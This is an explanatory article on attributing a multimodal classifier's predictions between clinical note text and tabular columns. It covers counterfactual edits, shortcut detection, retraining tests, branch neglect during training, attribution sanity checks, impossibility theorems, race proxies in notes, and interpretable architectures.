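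3. The method keeps an edited record if the predicted class changes and stays changed after several slightly noisy reconstructions of the image.
4. It puts back the original image, the original text, or both, and measures the log-odds of the original prediction each time.
5. It separates the effect of the image alone, the effect of the text alone and their interaction, and averages each over the edited records it kept.

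The method turns these three terms into shares as InterSHAP does for a single record, but uses an edited record as the reference. It needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients, and takes 45 to 71 seconds per record on one graphics processor.

The share depends on which edit the search finds. In the additive readmission model, "lives alone" contributes 0.50 to the total logit of 0.40, so removing the phrase lowers the logit to −0.10 and changes the prediction. If the search stops there, the columns haven't changed and the text gets 100%. Setting the number of earlier admissions to its reference value would also change the prediction, but would give the columns 100%. Averaging over several edits helps only if the search finds both kinds.

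Hasić and colleagues tested whether unusual shares could reveal shortcuts, which are clues that predict the label in the training data for the wrong reason. They planted three:

- In images of handwritten digits, a small corner marker indicated the digit 0 in 2% of the records.
- In the text that accompanied the digits, a line naming a site gave away the digit in 2% of the records.
- In 2,182 chest X-ray studies with reports, a hospital marker on the image indicated an abnormal result in 6% of the studies.

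The classifiers followed these clues against the other evidence in 83%, 77% and 97% of cases, and the tests used only those cases. The method compared each record's three signed terms with those of 200 digit records or 100 X-ray studies, and flagged the record if it ranked among the most unusual 10%.

| Records | Image share | Text share | Interaction share | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no shortcut | 39.6% | 41.2% | 19.2% | 0% |
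| Digits, corner marker | 74.9% | 15.2% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Digits, site line | 8.0% | 72.9% | 19.1% | 73.8% |
| X-rays, no shortcut | 18.8% | 71.7% | 9.4% | 0% |
| X-rays, hospital marker | 77.7% | 15.7% | 6.6% | 100% |

Flagging the most unusual 20% instead caught 81% of the site lines, but also wrongly flagged 4.4% of the ordinary digit records and 6.7% of the ordinary X-rays. These percentages come from very few records, at most 15 per group for the digits and 10 for the X-rays. The method compares each record with the model's usual behaviour, so it could miss a common shortcut. If half of all discharge notes contained a misleading template sentence, the model's reliance on it would look normal.

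InterSHAP detected the shortcuts about as well as the new method, with an AUROC of 0.985 on the digits and 1.000 on the X-rays, compared with 0.987 and 1.000. The edits have the advantage of showing where the shortcut is. The edited image regions overlapped the planted markers with a score of 0.97 on the digits and 0.84 on the X-rays, where 1 is a perfect match. The best competing methods scored 0.56 and 0.15. For the site line, the new method and an existing one, EAGLE, both scored 1.00.

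Hasić and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial model, on 47 dermatology cases. From the shortest third of the case descriptions to the longest, the text's share rose from 29.8% to 52.7% and the image's fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. They call this a correct measurement, but nobody knows the right share for these cases. A longer description also gives the search more sentences to edit, which could by itself raise the text's share.

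### Training a new model without the note

Retraining can give the opposite answer to blanking, because a new model can learn to replace what it has lost. Suppose a hospital gets these results:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original model, complete records | 0.75 |
| Original model, notes blanked | 0.62 |
| New model trained without notes | 0.74 |
| New model trained on notes only | 0.73 |

The original model relies heavily on the notes, but the hospital would lose almost nothing by training a model without them, because most of the information about readmission in the notes is also in the columns. These facts are consistent with each other and with a text share of 70%.

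Conversely, if blanking the notes left the AUROC at 0.75 but the notes-only model still scored 0.73, the original model would not have been using an informative input. A new model trained without notes might then also score 0.75, and the hospital could wrongly conclude that the notes contain nothing useful. The difference between blanking and retraining also makes the court study's ablations hard to interpret.

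In *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise*, Xu, Kou and colleagues (2025) measure a modality's usefulness with log-probabilities instead of accuracy. For each record, they take the log-probability that the full model gives to the correct answer and subtract the log-probability that a model without the modality gives to the same answer. If the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.50, the difference in log-probability is 0.18. This measure captures changes in probability that don't affect the predicted class. They used it on modalities such as audio and video, not on table columns.

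The result depends partly on how well the model encodes the table. *The Importance of Encoder Choice* (2026), a study of images and tables, warns that a weak table encoder can make fusion look more beneficial than it is. Notes could likewise appear useful only because they repeat facts that a better encoder would have found in the table. Accuracy also varies between training runs, so a drop of 0.01 means little unless the hospital trains each version several times.

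### Why a network may neglect one branch

A modality share near zero can be an accurate description of a network that never learned to use one of its branches. With a linear head and cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes/no outcome, the two branches receive these gradients during training:

text branch: (p − y) × w_t,  column branch: (p − y) × w_c

Both gradients contain the same error, p − y, where y is 1 if the patient was readmitted and 0 if not. Suppose a readmitted patient starts with p = 0.50, so the error is −0.50. If the text branch raises her logit to 3, p becomes 0.95 and the error shrinks to −0.05. The column branch then receives only a tenth of the original signal from this patient, even if it has learned nothing about her.

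Either branch can become predictive first. The transformer starts with useful features from pretraining, while the small feed-forward network starts with random weights. But the feed-forward network has only 20 inputs and may quickly learn a strong predictor such as earlier admissions, while fine-tuning usually changes a transformer in tiny steps. Wei and colleagues train their BERT-based models at a learning rate of 0.00001. If a hospital used such a low rate for the whole network, the feed-forward branch could remain almost untrained.

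According to Wei and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2020) observed that modalities converge at different speeds, so a joint model may fail to beat a model with only one modality. *MIND* (2025), a clinical prediction paper, cites Wu and colleagues (2022) as finding that a jointly trained model may learn some modalities well while the rest contribute little. Huang and colleagues (2022) analysed a simplified network in which modalities compete during training. According to *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* (2026), they showed that the random starting weights influence which modalities the network learns. Two training runs on the same records could therefore end with very different modality shares.

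Recent papers disagree about the remedy. *MIND* gives each modality its own prediction head, so that neither branch can reduce the other's error signal. The heart-sound study trains the branches separately before joining them. Wei and colleagues object that fixing each branch's training doesn't correct the model's reliance on the easier modality at prediction time, so they reweight the branch outputs instead. Xu and colleagues argue that holding back the stronger modality can make the final model worse, and that training should reinforce modalities with a high contribution.

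Attention across modalities can create another imbalance. *MultiModalPFN* (2026) shows that when tokens are of similar quality, the modality with more tokens gets more attention. With 400 text tokens and ten column tokens, the text would get about 98% of the attention. The readmission model avoids this because its words and columns don't share attention weights.

The heart-sound study combines blanking with linear probes to diagnose a neglected branch. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts the outcome from one branch's output. If the probe predicts well but blanking the branch changes nothing, the branch has useful information that the head doesn't use. If the probe does no better than a probe on the same branch before training, the branch has learned nothing useful for the task. For the text branch, the right comparison is BERT before fine-tuning, because its pretrained vectors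 may already predict readmission fairly well.

### Checking the attribution method itself

Attribution methods can produce plausible explanations that hardly depend on the model or its training data, as Kamalov illustrates with work by Adebayo and colleagues (2018). One check is to replace the trained weights with random ones and compute the attributions again. Suppose an analyst sums absolute scores over 400 tokens and ten columns. If a random network gives every feature a score of similar size, the text's share will be about 98%. A 98% share from the trained classifier would then be no evidence of what it learned.

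Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed removing the features with the highest attributions and retraining the model. If accuracy falls no further than after removing random features, the attributions may be wrong. But accuracy may also hold up because the same information remains in another input, such as the age column when the analyst removed the age only from the note. The positions of the removed features could also reveal the outcome if they differ between readmitted patients and others. This check is therefore better suited to ranking features than to dividing a prediction between modalities.

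A planted answer gives a more direct test. Hasić and colleagues paired images of digits with unrelated numbers in text. They trained one classifier to recognise the digit in the image and another to read the number in the text, so each needed only one modality. They then applied several attribution methods to 100 records per classifier:

| Method | Image share, image classifier | Image ranked first | Text share, text classifier | Text ranked first |
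|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 83.9% | 94.3% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 99.7% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 28.0% | 64.6% | 97.0% |
| EAGLE | 55.9% | 67.7% | 69.3% | 93.7% |
| MultiViz | 51.7% | 57.3% | 73.5% | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Counterfactual modality attribution | 87.7% | 100% | 88.5% | 100% |

The correct modality's share should be close to 100%. Multiplying inputs by gradients seems reliable on the image classifier, but it also gave the image 77% on the text classifier. MM-SHAP had the opposite bias, giving the text 55% on the image classifier. Testing on only one classifier would have hidden these biases. The two methods that treat each modality as a single player were right every time, while those that combined the scores of many image patches and tokens were often wrong. SHAPE, which divides accuracy over a whole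 dataset, attributed 87.8% to interaction on the image classifier, although the task had no interaction.

These results are for images and text, and come from a paper that proposes one of the methods. An analyst could run the same test on the readmission architecture by training one copy on labels that depend only on a code word in the note and another on labels that depend only on a column. Score averaging with a known weight also provides a known correct answer, but it can't test how a method handles interaction. The analyst should first check that each trained network relies on the planted clue, as Hasić and colleagues did for their shortcuts.

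### A protocol for the readmission classifier

Suppose a hospital wants to test the claim that its classifier relies mainly on the note. The claim is about one trained model, so the main tests don't require retraining it. Before looking at any results, the hospital chooses 1,000 test patients and decides that the claim must hold for at least 80% of them.

1. Train the two copies with planted answers and check that the attribution method ranks the right modality first in both. Then check that the text share of the real classifier differs from the shares of several copies with random weights.
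2. For each patient, calculate the logit with both modalities, the note only, the columns only and neither, using a sample of other patients as the reference. These four numbers give the modality totals and the interaction. Repeat with a blank note and average columns.
3. Swap notes between patients with similar columns, and swap columns between patients with similar notes.
4. Choose facts that appear in both sources, such as age and earlier admissions. Edit each fact in the note, in the column and in both.

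| Test | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Modality totals, two references | The note has the larger total with both | The order depends on the reference |
| Interaction | It is smaller than the difference between the totals | It is larger than the difference |
| Matched swaps | Swapping the note moves the logit more | Swapping the columns moves it as much or more |
| Edits of shared facts | Editing the note usually has the larger effect | Editing the column usually has the larger effect |

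The totals, the interaction and the swaps all have to support the claim. The edits are weaker evidence, because the model might use the column for age but the note for everything else.

If blanking either modality alone has little effect but blanking both has a large effect, the hospital should report that either source is enough for the model. If it also wants to know whether collecting notes is worthwhile, it has to train new models without notes, repeating the training several times for each. A small loss of accuracy in those models would not weaken the claim about the current model.

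The totals differ by 0.60 logits in both readmission models from the opening example, but the rule for interaction gives a different result for each. In the first model, there is no interaction, so this patient supports the claim. In the second, the interaction is 0.90. If all of it went to the columns, they would have 0.90 and the note 0.60, so this patient counts against the claim.

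## What a modality total says about the model's reasoning

People use modality shares to support claims about how a classifier reasons. A 70% text share might lead a hospital to say that its model mostly used the text, that the model ignores the type of insurance, that it would work without the tabular columns, or that it weighs a patient's history as a doctor would. The share alone doesn't establish any of these claims, and each needs different additional evidence.

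### "The model used mostly the text"

This claim is the closest to what a share measures. If the head adds the two modalities, the note moves the logit by the same amount whatever the columns contain, and 70% fairly describes how much the note contributed to moving this prediction away from the reference. If the modalities interact, the analyst also has to report the interaction, because the share alone can't show how much of the output would remain without the text, as with the three models that all had a 50% share.

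The claim also depends on what counts as text. Barlier and Skrlj's tree model takes text as named columns. They ranked these columns alongside the original ones by mean absolute SHAP value, and a column made from text came first on all three datasets. For programming questions, the quality of the title's spelling and capitalisation scored 1.10, while the highest-ranked original column, the question's main tag, scored 0.67.

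For one Amazon review that the model predicted readers would find helpful, the three listed contributions are +0.36 for engaging with the book's ideas, +0.18 for inspecting the book closely and +0.09 for a five-star rating. The text gets 0% of the total if contributions are grouped by input format, because the tree model takes only columns as input. The first two features come from the text, however, so it gets 0.54 of 0.63, or 86%, if contributions are grouped by the source of the information.

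The boundary between text and tabular inputs was already blurred in the original tables, since two of the columns for programming questions were the lengths of the title and the body. Hospital tables can have the same problem if someone fills in the discharge destination by reading the note. An analyst should total the attributions by branch to learn which branch a network relies on, but has to trace each column back to its source to learn whether a hospital still needs its notes.

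### "The model doesn't use race"

Rosen and Culotta conclude that their court model relies more on legally relevant content than on demographic attributes. Their best evidence comes from changing one field at a time. Replacing the defendant's recorded race moved the predicted probabilities by .0009 on average, compared with .0017 for age and .0032 for the number of prior cases. So the race field itself has little effect when the clerk's notes, the charges and the defendant's history stay the same.

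But all of those other inputs may carry information about race. The clerk's note, the top-scoring input, can contain both legal events and clues to the identities of the people involved. Rosen and Culotta withhold the records, partly because the notes name victims, witnesses and other third parties.

Removing such cues from legal text is difficult. California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from police narratives without names, explicit mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) used 1,445 police reports to test how well the arrested person's race could still be predicted from narratives redacted this way. Further removing locations and other physical descriptions eliminated only 43.1% of the remaining signal.

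Clinical notes have the same problem. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted explicit racial terms from nursing notes at two hospitals and trained models to tell Black patients from white patients. The best models reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.78. At the first hospital, removing the 25 most predictive words for each group lowered the score only to 0.73. Some cues were illnesses more common in one group, such as sickle cell disease. Others may reflect how nurses write. For example, "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of married white women but only 50% of married Black women.

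The same team then simulated a biased treatment decision. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults, randomly assigned half of them a condition that called for treatment, and made treatment more likely for white patients with the condition. A logistic regression learned to predict treatment from the words in the notes and one column that recorded the condition. When the treatment rates in the training data differed by 30 percentage points, the model recommended treatment almost 10 points less often for Black patients.

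This model has no race column, so race gets no attribution. Exact word attributions would not expose the bias either, because an auditor would see only words such as "pale" and "husband". Adam and colleagues showed redacted notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and said that about three quarters of their answers were complete guesses.

Features that correlate with a protected attribute absorb its attribution, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls "correlation laundering". Removing the attribute may not make the model fairer. In a synthetic test in *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions* (2021), deleting the sensitive feature barely changed the model's fairness or accuracy, because a correlated feature had the same effect.

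Rosen and Culotta describe their finding as one about feature sensitivity. They say it doesn't establish equal performance across demographic groups, because they didn't compare error rates between groups. A claim of equal performance would need that comparison first.

An analyst can then attribute the difference between groups instead of individual predictions. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) does this with Shapley values that add up to a measure of unfairness. Suppose the readmission model's average logit is 0.50 higher for patients with public insurance than for patients with private insurance. The gap is still 0.45 if the analyst replaces everyone's columns with random patients' values, but only 0.05 if the analyst replaces the notes instead. The notes then account for 0.45 of the 0.50, even if the insurance column scores close to zero for every patient. Part of the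 gap may be justified, for example because one group is sicker, and a version of the method allows for differences the analyst considers legitimate.

### "The low-scoring modality can be dropped"

The hospital has good reason to drop the columns if their total is close to zero for every patient and there is little interaction. Replacing them with the reference would then hardly change any prediction, and the hospital would save the cost of collecting them.

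The columns can have a small average attribution even if they matter a lot for a few patients. If a very low sodium adds 2 logits for 1% of patients and the column does nothing for the rest, its mean absolute attribution is only 0.02. A Shapley total can also be zero because the columns have opposite effects with and without the note, which cancel. Removing the columns from a complete record would then still change the prediction.

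A network can also learn from the fact that a modality is missing. In *MultiModN*, Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues (2023) trained a concatenation network to detect an enlarged heart from X-rays, time series, demographics and echocardiogram notes, replacing missing data with neutral values. They removed one modality from training records in only one of the two classes. At the highest level of removal, 80%, the network's AUROC fell to 0.385 on test records where the modality was missing from the other class instead. This was worse than guessing because the network had learned to treat the absence as a sign of the class. If a hospital stopped collecting such a modality, the network's predictions for all patients would shift towards that class. This problem would not show up in a modality total measured on complete records.

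Before dropping the columns, the hospital should therefore train a new model without them and compare the two models on small groups of patients as well as overall.

### "The model weighs evidence as an expert would"

People find this claim convincing when the highest scores go to facts that an expert would mention. Predictions can also look like an expert's. In one domestic violence case, the court model gave a probability of .995 that the court would order the defendant to stay away from the victim. The court issued no such order because, according to the clerk's note, it had no information about the victim. Rosen and Culotta call the prediction legally sensible, since charges like these routinely lead to a stay-away order. But a model that had learned only how often these charges lead to such orders would have made the same prediction.

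Attributions can't tell such models apart. Suppose a patient takes 12 medications, the reference is 8, and three additive models turn the number of medications into logits like this:

| Model | 8 (reference) | 10 | 12 (patient) | 14 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.30 |
| Peaked | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Flat after 10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.30 |

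Two more medications would raise this patient's predicted risk in the rising model, lower it in the peaked model and leave it unchanged in the flat one. Yet a doctor who thinks more medications mean more risk would approve of +0.30 in all three cases.

A better test is to ask doctors, before they see any output, how specific changes to a record should affect the risk, and then make those changes and run the model. Some of the records should contain a misleading cue, such as a long medication list for a patient whose several illnesses are well controlled.

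### The impossibility result

The medication example is a small case of a general theorem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to a change in its input. These methods satisfy completeness and a form of linearity. The linearity condition means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole model.

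In the example, linearity lets us score the medications separately from everything else, and completeness then fixes their score at 0.30 − 0, regardless of what happens at 10 or 14.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the patient's value and that the reference includes values outside the range the analyst is asking about. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with simple bends further away, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

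Under these assumptions, any behaviour near the patient can occur with any attribution in some model. The proof keeps the function fixed near the patient and changes it elsewhere until the difference from the reference equals the chosen score. Suppose an auditor's rule uses only the attribution and, for every model that responds to small changes in a feature, detects that response at least 90% of the time. Some model that ignores such changes has the same attribution, so the rule raises a false alarm for that model at least 90% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of features, so it also applies when scores are added into a modality total.

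The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might be more informative on real networks. To check, the team trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, with no text. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not reliably. The tests involved small changes, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients compare a record with a distant reference. The poor results therefore don't show that these methods divide the gap incorrectly, only that the division is weak evidence about what would happen if a patient's record changed a little.

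The theorem does not apply in some cases. In a linear model, a feature has the same effect everywhere, so its attribution and its distance from the reference determine its weight. A gradient correctly describes the effect of small enough changes. The most general way around the theorem is to run the model on the changed inputs. For ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a small sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. Narrower questions take fewer runs, and a single run is enough to find out what happens to one patient's logit when a particular note replaces hers.

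Comparing two attribution methods is a poor substitute for these runs. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. If SHAP and integrated gradients both assign 70% of the total attribution to the text, the agreement may come from their shared assumptions.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features. It also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail. For the readmission model, this suggests treating the patient's age in the note and in the column as one player, although that player would no longer belong to a single modality.

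### Totals as a screening tool

Modality totals can show where to look for problems in a model, even if they don't explain its reasoning. If the columns' total is close to zero for all patients, the tabular branch may not be working, and blanking it is a quick check. An unexpectedly high text total may mean that the notes reveal the label.

The cancer study by Rugolon and colleagues successfully used a modality ranking to decide what to test. The notes ranked high for colon and lung cancer, so the team tested the network without sentences about metastasis or tumour stage. They confirmed that the network relied partly on these sentences for colon cancer, but found no effect for lung cancer.

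Totals could also reveal drift. Suppose a hospital calculates them every month with the same model, reference and combining rule, and the average text total falls from 1.05 to 0.60 after doctors start using a new note template. The fall gives the hospital a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the template or a change in patients caused it.

A normal result is much less informative than an alarm. By the theorem, a model can respond to a feature in any way and still have an ordinary score, so screening can find some problems but can't rule them out.

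### Evidence from inside the network

An analyst can test directly whether the text vector contains the information in a column, using a probe:

1. Calculate the 768-number text vector for patients who weren't in the classifier's training data.
2. On some of these patients, train a simple classifier to predict the type of insurance from the vector.
3. Test it on the rest, and compare the result with that of a probe trained on shuffled insurance labels.

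If the probe does well, the text branch passes on information about insurance even when the insurance column's attribution is zero. Adam and colleagues ran similar tests, but they measured what can be inferred from the notes, not what a particular classifier retains.

A successful probe doesn't show that the head uses the information. To test that, the analyst can change the vector and rerun the head, for example by replacing the whole text vector with another patient's. With late fusion by concatenation, this gives exactly the same result as swapping the notes, because the text branch doesn't take the columns as input. It is also faster, since only the head has to run.

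Changing part of the vector provides new information. Let u be a direction of length 1 in the text vector that separates the two insurance groups. Moving the vector by a distance δ along u changes the logit of a linear head by:

Δz = δ × (w_t · u)

Suppose the groups' average vectors are 1.5 apart along u. If w_t · u is 0.2, moving a patient's vector along u from one group's average to the other's changes the logit by 0.30. If w_t · u is zero, the insurance type can still be read from the vector along u, but it doesn't affect the logit through that direction. If the head has hidden layers, the analyst has to run it on the changed vector, and the effect can differ between patients. The direction may also encode legitimate information, such as whether a patient has an illness that is more common in one group, so the 0.30 can't be attributed to insurance alone.

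The same calculation works for concepts. "Lives alone", "widowed" and "no family nearby" all suggest social isolation, but token attributions split that concept across several words. An analyst can instead find the direction that separates notes that mention isolation from those that don't, and measure how the logit changes along it.

Barlier and Skrlj use columns that represent concepts from the start, so SHAP can score those concepts directly. They say this gives every prediction a transparent audit trail, but warn that the language models can build biases into the columns, which the tree model may then amplify. For example, a column that rates a title's spelling might partly record whether the writer is a native speaker, and readers couldn't tell this from the column's name.

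### Models that show each contribution

Some models are designed so that nobody has to estimate the split afterwards. The simplest has an additive head, in which each branch produces its own part of the logit:

z = b + f(t) + g(c)

The intensive-care study by Bakumenko and colleagues and most of Hessel and Lee's image-and-text tasks suggest that the loss in accuracy can be small. The loss would be larger on a task that depends on combinations of words and columns.

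The split is exact for a given network, but the data don't determine it when the note and the table contain the same fact. Even with an additive head, f can pick up race or insurance from the note.

MultiModN processes one modality at a time. It starts with a learned state vector, which each modality's encoder updates in turn. Prediction layers can use the state after every step, so a user can see how the probability changes after each modality. If a modality is missing, the model skips its encoder. In the test where a concatenation network did worse than guessing, MultiModN lost only about 10%.

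Swamy and colleagues report that MultiModN matched concatenation on all ten tasks. Two of these tasks were heart diagnoses whose inputs included free text and demographic columns, and the text was the most important input for both. Those two tasks used data from only 921 patients, with about 90 in each test set, so a small loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed. MultiModN and the concatenation model also both started from vectors that other networks had already extracted.

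MultiModN shows how the prediction changes at each step, but the changes depend on the order of the modalities, which is fixed in this version. In a similar network that behaved like the second readmission model from the opening example, the note would add 0.60 logits if it came first and 1.50 if it came last. MultiModN can also run each encoder alone, but the separate effects would then leave out the interaction. Neither method determines how to divide the interaction between modalities.

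Turning text into readable columns has a measurable cost. Barlier and Skrlj compared a tree model that used the original columns and ten text-derived ones with a model that also received compressed word counts and text embeddings, neither of which people can read:

| AUROC | Readable columns only | With unreadable text vectors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter projects | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.005 |
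| Amazon book reviews | 0.837 | 0.851 | 0.014 |
| Programming questions | 0.932 | 0.970 | 0.038 |

The loss in accuracy is smallest for Kickstarter, where the text is only a short title, and largest for the long programming questions. The SHAP analysis covers only the model with readable columns, so it provides no audit trail for the most accurate version.
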